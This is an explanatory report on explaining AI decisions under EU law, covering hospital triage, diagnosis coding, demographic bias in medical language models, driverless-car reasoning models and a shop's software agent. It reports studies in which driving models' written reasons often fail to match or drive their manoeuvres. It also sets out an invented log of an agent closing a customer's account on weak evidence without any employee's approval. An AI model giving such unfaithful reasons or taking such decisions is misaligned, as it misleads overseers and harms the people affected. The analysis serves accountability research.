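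Smaller design changes can make a model easier to interpret with little or no loss of performance. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of an earlier experiment, describes a change to the neurons that raised the share people could quickly interpret from 35% to 60% without reducing performance, though partly, perhaps, by making other features harder to find. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the design of an old image model, with the same size and training data, made at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, when almost none had been before.

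Deleting the "Both together" line would reduce average accuracy if most patients with both phrases turn out to have panic attacks. The hospital might still delete it, accepting more false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. With a readable formula, it can at least make that choice deliberately.

### The step that stays opaque

The concept scores still come from a neural network that nobody can read. If it gave "current chest pain" a score of 0 because the note said "tightness across the chest", the table would be clear but the decision would be wrong. The patient is more likely to notice this mistake than one inside an ordinary classifier, because they know whether they had chest pain and can spot the false score without understanding the network. This advantage would be much smaller for vague concepts such as "looks unwell".

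Concept scores that can take any value between 0 and 1 create a harder problem. Suppose the hospital deletes the "Both together" line and retrains the network on the same past decisions. The network could learn to lower its chest pain score whenever a note mentions anxiety. A chest pain score of 0.65 instead of 1 would bring the total back to −0.62, and the patient would wait again. The table would show a moderate score for chest pain and only a small deduction for anxiety, so the doctors couldn't see that the effect they had removed was back.

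The hospital can make this harder by training the concept scores only on nurses' answers about each concept, not on the final triage results, and by rounding every score to 0 or 1. Rounding discards real uncertainty, so it may reduce accuracy. Technicians can also delete "history of anxiety" from a sample of notes and run the network again to check that the score for chest pain stays the same.

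## Language models in healthcare

When a language model affects a patient's care, the patient may have a right to an explanation under the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act, depending on what the hospital uses the model for and whether a clinician takes a meaningful part in the decision. Emergency triage is one of the better protected uses. Patients whose doctors relied on a model's diagnosis usually have a weaker claim, although a wrong diagnosis can do as much harm as a wrong triage decision.

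### Which right applies to which use

The last column of the table describes the position from December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems start to apply.

| Use of the language model | GDPR right to the logic involved | Article 86 of the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sets a patient's triage level alone | Yes | Covered, but adds little |
| Proposes a triage level that a nurse properly reviews | Doubtful | Yes |
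| Assesses whether a public insurer must pay for rehabilitation | Only if no official takes a meaningful part | Yes |
| Proposes a diagnosis to a doctor | Usually not | No |
| Assigns billing codes to a discharge summary | Usually not | No |

The rehabilitation case falls under Annex III because the list includes systems that assess people's eligibility for public services, including healthcare. That entry applies only to public authorities and organisations acting on their behalf, so a private insurer that used the same model to reject a claim could fall outside it.

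The triage entry probably covers triage at a hospital desk as well as over the phone. Recital 58 justifies the entry by the critical situations in which these systems make decisions, and a patient with chest pain at the desk is in such a situation. A supplier might still argue that the entry covers only phone triage, because it is awkwardly worded. It deals mainly with classifying emergency calls and dispatching ambulances, and mentions patient triage only at the end.

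A model that reads a patient's notes and flags a possible blood clot in the lung is a medical device, because its developer intends it for diagnosis. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that most such software needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, and is therefore high-risk under the AI Act. But Annex III doesn't list diagnosis, so Article 86 doesn't apply. If the doctor also examines the patient and reaches their own conclusion, the GDPR right probably doesn't apply either.

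It is less clear whether the right to explanation covers chatbots that patients consult directly. Li applies the GDPR's right of access to them in *Patient rights and AI medical chatbots*, but the right to information about the logic involved helps only if the chatbot makes a decision. An app that tells a user their chest pain is probably harmless gives advice, which the user can ignore. If the app also controls who gets an appointment, the user has a much stronger claim to an explanation.

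### The 2026 amendments and the proposed device law

During negotiations on the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the European Parliament wanted to move medical devices from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. High-risk products in Section A must meet the requirements of both the Act and their own product law. For products in Section B, the Act leaves nearly everything to the product law.

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that come with it. The industry association MedTech Europe supported the move. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps detect cancer in tissue samples. The software's maker already has to prove clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, so, it argues, a second procedure would add work but no useful safety check.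 Taylor Wessing reports that the final compromise left devices in Section A. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the compromise also lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where a product law already gives equivalent protection. The Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of Article 86, so it is hard to see how the Commission could use this power to limit the right to explanation.

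The Commission's separate proposal to revise the Medical Device Regulation, published in December 2025, includes the same move. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the Act's substantive requirements for high-risk systems would then no longer apply to devices. The Commission could still adopt specific rules for them later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026).

Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't give patients a right to an explanation when their doctors use a diagnostic model, so they would lose no such right if medical devices were moved to Section B of Annex I. Triage patients might lose theirs, because a triage tool can be both a medical device and an Annex III system. Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's provisions to high-risk products in Section B, and Article 86 isn't one of them. Read literally, this would remove the right for any triage tool that is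 also a high-risk device. A patient could answer that the tool is also high-risk under Annex III, which the move wouldn't change. Lawmakers could resolve the question by adding a sentence to the text.

Copying the AI Act's requirements into device law wouldn't restore the right to explanation. According to the recitals to the 2026 amendments, Section B laws will in time incorporate requirements matching Articles 8 to 15. Those articles cover the information and oversight tools that hospital staff receive, but not the duty to notify patients (Article 26(11)) or the right to explanation (Article 86).

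The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several member states support limiting the AI Act for devices. The Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's proposed text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the same day, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from independent testing, so it isn't neutral. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027.

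### What a patient is owed and what a clinician needs

A nurse has to decide within seconds whether to overrule a model's score of 0.35, while the patient may want to know months later whether the score gives them grounds to complain. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction between people who decide with a program's help and people affected by the decision. Its decision-maker is a company director, who is solely responsible for the decision and needs an explanation to check whether the program's recommendation is plausible. A doctor who follows a model's suggestion is in a comparable position. Two of the properties the paper lists for explanations separate the nurse from the patient especially clearly, because the nurse needs an explanation immediately and the patient needs one that the hospital has saved.

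French law explicitly distinguishes what patients must be told from what clinicians must be able to understand. Since 2021, health professionals who use a device based on machine learning have had to tell the patient that they are using it and, where appropriate, share the result. The device's designers must make sure that the clinicians who use it can understand how it works.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires free and informed consent in medicine, and national laws set out the details. German doctors, for example, must explain a treatment's expected effects, risks and alternatives before the patient agrees to it. If a doctor recommends blood thinners after a model's output indicates a clot, the patient can ask why the doctor thinks there is one before deciding whether to take them.

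But the doctor has to explain the treatment, not the program, and it is unsettled how much they must say about the program, if anything. Consent also does little for a triage patient who is told to wait, because nobody has proposed a treatment. A signature on a treatment form does not count as the explicit consent that the GDPR requires before a model alone can make a decision using health data.

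Patients can also ask for their medical records. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a patient who suspected a dentist of malpractice was entitled to a free first copy without giving a reason. If a hospital stores a language model's suggested diagnosis in the file, the patient can see it even where no right to explanation applies, but would not learn why the model suggested it.

The Medical Device Regulation also requires an authority to help an injured patient obtain the manufacturer's documentation if the authority has reason to believe that a device caused the damage. The new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. Courts will also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes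 it excessively difficult to prove. These rules could give a patient's expert far more material than a letter from the hospital, but the patient has to be ready to sue.

### Explaining diagnosis codes

Hospitals translate discharge summaries into standard codes for diagnoses and treatments, mostly for billing and statistics. Researchers have studied for years how to explain the codes that models assign. A coding mistake by itself rarely has a significant effect on the patient. But a wrong code for an anxiety disorder could stay in the file, and staff might copy it into the next emergency note.

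*An Explainable CNN Approach for Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Text* (2021) points out that a coded note no longer shows the reasons for its codes. Explanations are meant to restore those reasons by highlighting the passage that supports each code. They are intended for human coders, who should then get through long files faster and with fewer errors, as *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* (2022) describes.

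James Mullenbach and colleagues published an influential early system in 2018. Their network calculated a separate set of attention weights for each code and presented the passage with the highest weights as the explanation. A physician rated passages for a sample of predicted codes. The network's passages did well, but so did those from a method that looked for text resembling the code's official description. That method did not use the network's calculation, so the ratings are evidence that the passages were plausible, not that they were faithful.

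Later systems learned from passages that professional coders had marked as evidence, but marking them takes a lot of paid work. In 2024, Joakim Edin and colleagues tried to do without the marked passages. They trained a model to react less to tiny changes in its input and combined attention weights with gradients to find the evidence. This worked about as well as training a model on marked passages.

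*The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) also found the two approaches similarly successful, but noted that the newer one still used marked passages to set the score above which a word counts as evidence. Training on marked passages produced more exact matches and fewer cases of missing or wrong evidence. Some explanations consisted of word fragments, such as "pirin" from "aspirin", and the paper suggests highlighting whole words instead.

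A more serious problem for patients is that explanations of false positives are hard to evaluate, because nobody marks the evidence for a code that shouldn't be there. Yet a patient with a wrong anxiety code needs to find the exact passage that caused the error, perhaps "mother has anxiety".

### The same emergency with different patients

The coding studies examine what led to a single output. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) tested how outputs change across many cases when only the patient's social details differ. They had a language model write 500 emergency cases and presented each one in 24 versions. One version had no social details, and the others added a label such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income" to the same medical facts. Nine models then answered four questions about each version, giving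 432,000 answers in total. The questions covered urgency, further tests, treatment and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

The mental health question showed the largest differences. For example, GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend an assessment for unhoused patients than for the same patients without a label. The effects on urgency were much smaller. Across all models, several labels, including "Black" and "unhoused", raised the urgency score by 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1.

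The 23 labels, 4 questions and 9 models allowed 828 comparisons, about 41 of which would look significant by chance at the 5% level. The 2025 version in *Nature Medicine* is stronger, with 1,000 cases, half of them real, and more than 1.7 million answers. The patterns appeared in all nine models and survived corrections for multiple comparisons, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients, and they recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated.

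Newer models have since replaced all nine, and multiple-choice questions about written cases differ considerably from hospital practice. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the researchers plan to simulate longer clinical conversations and run pilots in hospitals. Other studies suggest that the problem isn't confined to these models. Bhansali (2025) tested whether simple prompt instructions could reduce socioeconomic bias and found that some disparities remained. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that three Chinese models differed in their biases. Qwen, for instance, suggested less pain medication for women. A hospital therefore can't rely on tests of a model other than the one it uses.

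An explanation of a single decision would rarely have revealed the urgency pattern. A difference of 0.018 means the label changes the overall result by about 2 patients in 100. A hospital that reran one patient's note without the word "unhoused" would usually get the same triage level and could truthfully write that the word had made no difference. Omar and colleagues calculated that they needed 252 cases per group to detect a small effect.

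In some models, the mental health effect was large enough that a single rerun would often have shown it. The patient could then complain, though they still wouldn't know whether the same thing happened to others. But someone has to think of testing the label, and the model's written reasons may not mention it. Recommendations can shift without any sign of this in the text, which Omar and colleagues call implicit bias.

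If certain labels in patients' notes move them up a queue, some of the patients they overtake will have no label in their notes. Deleting words from those notes can't reveal why these patients waited longer. To find out, the hospital, its supplier or an authority would have to run the model on many notes.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

If clinicians could spot bad recommendations from the accompanying explanations, patients would have less to contest afterwards. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 randomised study in *JAMA*. They gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased ones,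 such as a model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted areas of the X-ray.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Standard prediction | +2.9 |
| Standard prediction with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 |
| Biased prediction with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased predictions, and that small gain could be due to chance. These were image models, however, and a written explanation may be easier to check than a highlighted patch of lung.

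In 2025, Philipp Spitzer and colleagues tested written explanations with radiologists, who made 2,020 assessments of patient cases. Some worked alone, some saw only a language model's diagnosis, some saw a comparison of several possible diagnoses, and some saw the diagnosis with a chain of thought. The chain of thought helped most, improving accuracy by 12.2% over working alone and by 7.2% over seeing only the diagnosis. This is the best evidence here that explanations from language models can help clinicians, although the average also includes cases where the model was right.

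A smaller trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, also from 2025, tested how incorrect model advice affected diagnoses by 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had been trained to use AI. One group saw correct ChatGPT recommendations on six cases, while the other saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of them. Average diagnostic scores were about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. Doctors in the second group were free to ignore the advice, but many evidently didn't. No group saw the incorrect recommendations without the written reasoning, so the trial doesn't show whether the reasoning made them more convincing.

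Clinicians may benefit from forming their own view before seeing a model's advice. In 15 clinics in Nairobi, a tool based on a language model checked clinicians' records during visits and warned them only when it detected a possible mistake. Robert Korom and colleagues reported in 2025 that, across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study did not measure the effect of the tool's explanations separately.

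None of these trials required the explanations to be faithful, so an explanation that helped a radiologist could still give the patient a false reason if the hospital copied it into an Article 15 letter.

### Validation and the patient's own case

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that hospitals should rely on thorough validation of a model on many patients instead of explanations of individual decisions. A highlighted area on an X-ray shows where a model found something important, but not what it found there. Clinicians tend to assume that the model relied on the sign they would have looked for themselves. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Ghassemi and colleagues still consider explanation methods useful for finding faults in a model as a whole, but they warn against requiring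 explanations for clinical use.

Later evidence mostly supports them on safety. Omar and colleagues found the demographic differences by testing models on many cases, and the explanations in the *JAMA* study did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions. However, EU law already requires explanations for some uses. A hospital with a thoroughly validated triage model still has to explain its solely automated decisions, because the GDPR makes no exception for accurate models.

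But validation alone, like approval by an independent body, gives patients nothing they can use to contest their own case. Suppose 10,000 patients received the model's advice to wait, and 50 of them (0.5%) turned out to have a serious emergency. These figures and those below are invented.

The patient would be in a stronger position if the hospital broke the results down by what patients' notes contained. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 patients had both "chest pain" and "history of anxiety" in their notes, and 12 of them (3%) had a serious emergency. The model would then have missed emergencies six times as often in this group as among everyone it told to wait. The counterfactual explanation shows that the phrase about anxiety made the patient wait, and the patient needs to know this to ask for the right figures. Those figures show that the pattern is dangerous. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does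 not clearly oblige the hospital to supply these figures, but the hospital would have little excuse for not having them.

### A letter the hospital could send

Suppose the triage classifier decided alone and the hospital has kept the exact version it used. Technicians have rerun it on the patient's note, and doctors have approved the wording of the reply. The hospital could honestly write:

> When you arrived at our emergency desk, a computer program decided that you should wait, and no member of staff reviewed that decision. The program used the note that our staff typed about you, which we enclose, and gave it an urgency score of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Patients who score 0.5 or more, a limit the hospital chose, see a doctor at once. We have run the same program on changed versions of your note. Without the words "history of anxiety", you would have scored 0.80 and seen a doctor at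 once. These words lower the score much more when a note also mentions chest pain. Removing your pulse and blood pressure readings did not change your score. We do not know why the program learned to score notes like yours in this way. Your score does not prove that your chest pain was harmless or that anxiety caused it. If the note is wrong or incomplete, or if you think your history of anxiety should not have counted, you can tell us, and a doctor who took no part in the decision will review it and send you their reasons.

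The letter covers the procedure, the data and the result, and the patient can dispute each of them. An expert with access to the model could check every statement about the scores. The letter probably meets the Court of Justice's standard, though no court has ruled on a letter like it. It omits several things the patient may want to know, because rerunning the model on one note can't reveal them.

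| What the letter cannot say | Where an answer might come from |
| --- | --- |
| Why the model learned to lower the score for anxiety | The training notes and their labels, if the supplier still has them |
| Whether other words in the note also affected the score | More reruns, including combinations of words |
| Whether anxiety should count against someone with chest pain | The reviewing doctor and the hospital's triage rules |
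| Whether the model disadvantages women or other groups | Tests on a large number of notes |
| Whether seeing a doctor sooner would have prevented harm | A medical expert |

A hospital that rents its model may be unable to write the third paragraph of the letter, because the supplier might have replaced the model since the visit. To avoid this, the hospital could run a few standard tests on every note that scores below the threshold and store the results with the decision.

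## Language models in vehicles and other autonomous systems

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 40 km/h when a pedestrian steps onto the road 25 metres ahead. The car brakes too late and breaks the pedestrian's leg. The taxi's driving model writes a reason for each manoeuvre, and just before the accident it wrote "Keep speed because the lane ahead is clear". The pedestrian asks the taxi company why the car didn't stop. Unlike the triage patient, the pedestrian has no file with the company, and no EU law clearly entitles them to an answer.

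### A pedestrian, a passenger and a customer

The GDPR helps the pedestrian a little. Camera footage in which someone is recognisable is personal data, so they can ask the company for a copy of any footage it has kept. Under Article 11, the company doesn't have to identify people in its footage just to answer requests, but the pedestrian can get around this by supplying the time and place of the accident.

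Information about the logic involved is much harder to get, because Article 22 would have to cover the failure to brake. The pedestrian could argue that it does, since the Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly, no human took part, and a broken leg is a significant effect. But the model was choosing a path for the car, not assessing this particular person, and would have treated any stranger in the same position alike. Applying Article 22 to braking would also be impractical, because it is a prohibition with exceptions, and the company would need the consent of everyone on the pavement or a law that authorised such decisions. A court would probably reject the claim, though none seems to have ruled on one.

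The right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply to motor vehicles either. Like drones and trains, they are listed in Section B of Annex I, where the European Parliament wanted to put medical devices, so Article 2(2) leaves them almost entirely to vehicle law. Article 86 also excludes critical infrastructure, so it wouldn't apply to an AI system that controlled traffic lights.

A passenger refused a ride by the same company has a better claim. Suppose a language model checks passengers' messages for threats and blocks someone who wrote "I'm going to kill it at my interview". This decision concerns an identified person and uses their data. If the company closes the passenger's account, it ends a contract, which is a legal effect. Refusing a single ride is less clearly a significant effect, although it could be one for a wheelchair user with no other way home. The Dutch fine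 against Uber doesn't settle this, because it concerned drivers who lost income. If Article 22 applies, the company must give the passenger the same kind of explanation that the hospital must give its patient. Rerunning the model once without the message would provide most of that explanation.

The third case involves a software agent, a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending a command, and receives the result before choosing the next one. An online shop's agent reads a customer's records and closes their account. If no employee is meaningfully involved, Article 22 covers the decision and the shop must explain it. Annex III of the AI Act doesn't list account closures or passenger bans, so Article 86 applies to neither.

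### Approval rules and data recorders

Vehicle law is mostly designed to prevent accidents. A manufacturer needs an authority's approval for each type of vehicle before selling it, and Regulation 2022/1426 sets the requirements for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The scheme has so far limited registrations to 1,500 per type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for the removal of that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at up to 30 km/h.

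An automated valet parking system must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its direction of travel. Examiners test this by placing the smallest road user the system can detect in awkward positions, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. These rules have been in force since 24 March 2026, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*. In June, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted wider rules for automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as Regulation 185.

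Tests like these could do more to protect pedestrians than any explanation. But they take place before a vehicle is sold, and passing them doesn't oblige anyone to tell an injured person what went wrong.

Recorders hold some of that information. New cars in the EU must store data such as speed and braking from just before, during and after a collision. *EU ADS Type Approval*, an independent guide, also lists data recording and monitoring on the road among the requirements of Regulation 2022/1426. To protect drivers' privacy, the EU's general rules on recorders require that the data not identify the car or its owner, and national authorities may obtain them only for accident research and analysis. For driverless vehicles, however, German law also lets injured people request stored data that they need for a claim.

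An expert can learn a lot from such data without understanding the model. The distance a car needs to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. At 40 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², this gives about 20 metres. An attentive human driver would therefore have stopped 5 metres short of the pedestrian. If the recorder shows that the taxi began to brake only 6 metres away, it was still travelling at about 23 km/h when it hit them. The accident was avoidable, whatever the reason for the late braking.

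### Suing the manufacturer

In several member states, including Germany, the keeper of a vehicle generally has to compensate an injured pedestrian even if nobody was at fault, so the pedestrian may receive compensation without any explanation. The cause matters more if the pedestrian sues the manufacturer, or if the taxi company's insurer tries to recover its money from the manufacturer.

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) governs claims against manufacturers. It originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) changed this to 8 December. Cars sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive.

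The pedestrian must prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. As in an injured patient's case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which here might include sensor data and test results. According to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 Chart*, the disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must keep it confidential.

If a manufacturer ignores the order, the court presumes that the car was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use. A car that drives into someone standing in plain view in daylight might qualify, but one that hits someone who ran out from behind a van probably wouldn't. Chambers' *Defective by Design* attaches most importance to the presumption for technically complex cases, which requires only that a defect be likely. This presumption can also cover the link between the defect and the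 injury, and an opaque driving model seems complex enough to trigger it. The manufacturer can still rebut each presumption.

The law firm CMS warns that manufacturers may respond by disclosing massive amounts of material, which won't always help the claimant. The directive partly addresses this by allowing a court to require manufacturers to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. This is the closest thing the pedestrian has to a right to explanation, but it requires a lawsuit.

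It remains unclear when an automated car is defective. Fresz and colleagues ask whether it is enough that a human driver would have avoided the accident. The taxi was defective by that standard, because a human could have stopped. Critics reply that automated cars may have fewer accidents overall and fail in different situations than people do, so courts should judge the system as a whole. Under either standard, a manufacturer can't escape liability just because it didn't foresee how its model would behave in this situation.

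### From captions to driving models that write reasons

Researchers at first used language only to describe and explain automated driving. In 2018, Jinkyu Kim and colleagues published BDD-X, a dataset that paired driving videos with human-written explanations, such as that a car slowed because the light was red. They used the dataset to train a text generator that captioned the behaviour of a separate driving network without affecting how it drove.

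Newer systems combine the two tasks. In 2023, the British company Wayve presented LINGO-1, which commented on driving. In 2024, it presented LINGO-2, which also produces the car's path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), by the chip company NVIDIA, describes a model that processes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a reason, and then produces a trajectory of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds. The part that computes the trajectory receives both the reason and the information from the images, so the reason can influence the driving, but the model can also bypass it.

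The latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and processes footage from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA released it in August 2026, according to its *LLM Info*. It is mainly a tool for developers, who can use it to train smaller models that fit in a car. After an accident, a company could run the large model on the taxi's video and get a fluent explanation, but from a different model than the one that was driving.

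The training data give another reason to doubt the models' explanations. Human drivers rarely record why they braked, so developers reconstruct the reasons. In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), software first identifies the driver's manoeuvre from the recorded trajectory. Several models then propose reasons that fit both the images and the manoeuvre, and the method keeps the reason they agree on most. Alpamayo 2 Super also uses the car's later path by default when it labels driving clips with reasons. A model trained on such data learns to write plausible justifications for a manoeuvre.

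### Whether the stated reason matches the manoeuvre

A driving model's reasons are easier to check than a triage model's in one respect, because a reason usually names a manoeuvre and the trajectory shows whether the car would carry it out. *Alpamayo-R1* uses this check in training. Software translates the trajectory into simple actions, such as "slow down" or "steer left", and compares them with the written reason. The model gets a reward of 1 if both speed and direction match, and 0 otherwise.

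The table shows how different rewards affected a small version with 0.5 billion parameters. Another AI model graded the reasons from 0 to 5 by comparing them with reference reasons. A close encounter means the car came too near another road user.

| Training | Quality of reasons | Match with trajectory | Close encounters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
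| Plus rewards for good reasons and matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for good reasons, matching and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the researchers rewarded only the quality of the stated reasons, the reasons improved but matched the driving less often. A company that judged its explanations by how well they read would have thought it was making progress.

Even the better figures may not reflect failures in particular manoeuvres. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) selected scenes in which a model stated in its reasoning that it would move left or right. AutoVLA, a model from another group, went the stated way in 187 of 202 scenes. The later Alpamayo-1.5 did no better than a coin toss, going the stated way in 71 of 155.

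That second result may be too harsh, because the researchers judged direction by which side the trajectory ended on. A car that moves slightly right within its lane still ends up on the left if the road bends left. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) avoided much of this problem by having people judge 150 outputs of the same model in their road context. They first checked whether each reason was true to the scene, safe and logical. Fifty failed, mostly because they mentioned something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 didn't match the trajectory, which left 74 of the 150 outputs with both a reliable reason and a matching manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the rate on ordinary roads could be quite different.

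When the reason was reliable, trajectories that didn't match it were also unsafe more often (27%, compared with 3% of those that matched). This difference rests on only nine unsafe trajectories, but it suggests that a car could check its own outputs while driving. The best automatic check, which used lane positions as well as the trajectory, reached an F1 score of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on which language model did the judging. It still raised many false alarms, and it would have found nothing wrong in the taxi's case, because the car kept its speed as the reason stated.

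Even when a model's stated reason matches its driving, the reason may have played no part in it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, point out that a model could compute its trajectory directly from the images and write a fitting reason alongside it. They compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes and found that further training often improved the trajectories even where the reasons stayed the same or got worse.

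Manalu and colleagues tested the influence of the reason directly. They kept the images fixed, edited the model's reason and measured how far the trajectory moved on average. From this they subtracted the movement that a harmless rewording caused:

$$\Delta = D(\text{edited},\text{original}) - D(\text{reworded},\text{original})$$

Yu and colleagues found that reversing the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason moved its trajectory by 0.64 metres on average, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres it moved when they blanked out the cameras. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Yu and colleagues cite another study, VLADriveBench, which also found that the reasons shape Alpamayo-1.5's driving but not ORION's. The reasons therefore have some influence in at least one current model, though the images have far more.

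Asking a model what it would have done in a different situation is no safer. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered better didn't tend to produce more accurate trajectories for the changed scenes. The pedestrian's lawyer therefore shouldn't rely on a driving model's statement that it would have braked for someone in a brighter coat.

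Developers could instead force the car to carry out the stated manoeuvre. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that most methods only encourage the car's action to match the stated manoeuvre, and that guarantees come mainly from rule-based programs outside the driving model. Such a program could ensure that the car does what it stated, but not that a claim such as "the lane ahead is clear" is true.

### What an investigator needs and what the pedestrian needs

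An accident investigator wants to find the fault before it injures someone else. The explanation they need can be long and technical, and it doesn't have to be complete. Fresz and colleagues argue that a method is useful if it reveals one relevant defect, even if it explains nothing else about the model. An injured pedestrian, by contrast, needs a short account of one accident that they can use in a claim.

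Older driving systems gave investigators more evidence. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, American investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, including between a vehicle and a bicycle. They could tell because the system's separate components passed these classifications to one another, whereas a model that turns images directly into a trajectory needn't produce any.

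NVIDIA suggests that written reasons can help show whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. The taxi's written reason, "the lane ahead is clear", points to perception. But if that reason had little influence on the trajectory, the model may have represented the pedestrian internally and still failed to brake, so the investigator needs to test whether perception failed.

The best test is to rerun the model that was in the car on the recorded scene with one thing changed. Manalu and colleagues did something similar when they erased objects from camera images. The model's new reasons never mentioned the erased object, but the trajectory didn't always follow the new reason. An investigator could change the pedestrian's dark coat to a light one, check that the edit looks natural, and see whether the car now brakes in time.

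| Method | For the investigator | For the pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorder data and video | Shows when the car braked and whether it could have stopped | Very useful once an expert has summarised them |
| The model's stated reason | Suggests where to look | Risky alone, but useful if the video contradicts it |
| Rerun with one change to the scene | Tests a suspected cause | Gives a short counterfactual explanation |
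| Attribution or tracing inside the model | Can help to locate the fault | Too technical to use directly |
| Reruns on many similar scenes | Shows whether the fault is general | Supports the claim that the car was defective |

The company would have to word the counterfactual carefully. "The car would have stopped if you had worn a light coat" sounds like advice, or even blame. In a claim, the same result is a strong argument that the car is defective, because it means the car fails to brake for people in dark clothes.

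### What an agent's log can establish

For the customer whose account the agent closed, the most useful evidence is the action log, a record of each step that the agent took. An invented log might read:

| Time | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 09:14:02 | Opened payment record: two refunds in one month |
| 09:14:09 | Opened emails: customer complains angrily about missing parcels |
| 09:14:15 | Wrote: "Pattern consistent with refund abuse" |
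| 09:14:16 | Sent command: close account |

If the log is complete, it shows what the agent did, in what order, and that no employee approved the closure. It is especially useful for finding omissions, such as this agent's failure to open the delivery records, which would have shown that neither parcel arrived. The customer can contest the decision on that ground without knowing anything about the model.

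The log doesn't show why the agent closed the account. The agent opened the emails, but that doesn't prove they mattered, and the sentence about refund abuse is only the model's own explanation. The shop can find out more by replaying the session from 09:14:09 with and without the angry email. Suppose the agent closes the account in 88 of 100 replays with the email and 31 of 100 without it. In that case, the customer's tone made a large difference, and the shop should disclose that. The replays show only how the model tends to behave, so they can't prove the email decided the original run.

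To replay the agent's steps, the shop must have kept the exact model version, its instructions and everything the agent received at each step, because the live records may have changed since. It must also replace the real "close account" command with a harmless copy. The software around the agent should write the log, since an agent that reports its own actions might leave some out. If several agents work together, the shop needs all their logs, because the decisive step may be in any of them.

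The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. Neither duty covers this agent, because closing a shop account isn't a high-risk use. The GDPR doesn't explicitly require an action log either, and it limits how long the shop may keep personal data. But the shop must explain the procedure "actually applied" to the customer's data, and that will be hard if it no longer knows which records the agent opened.
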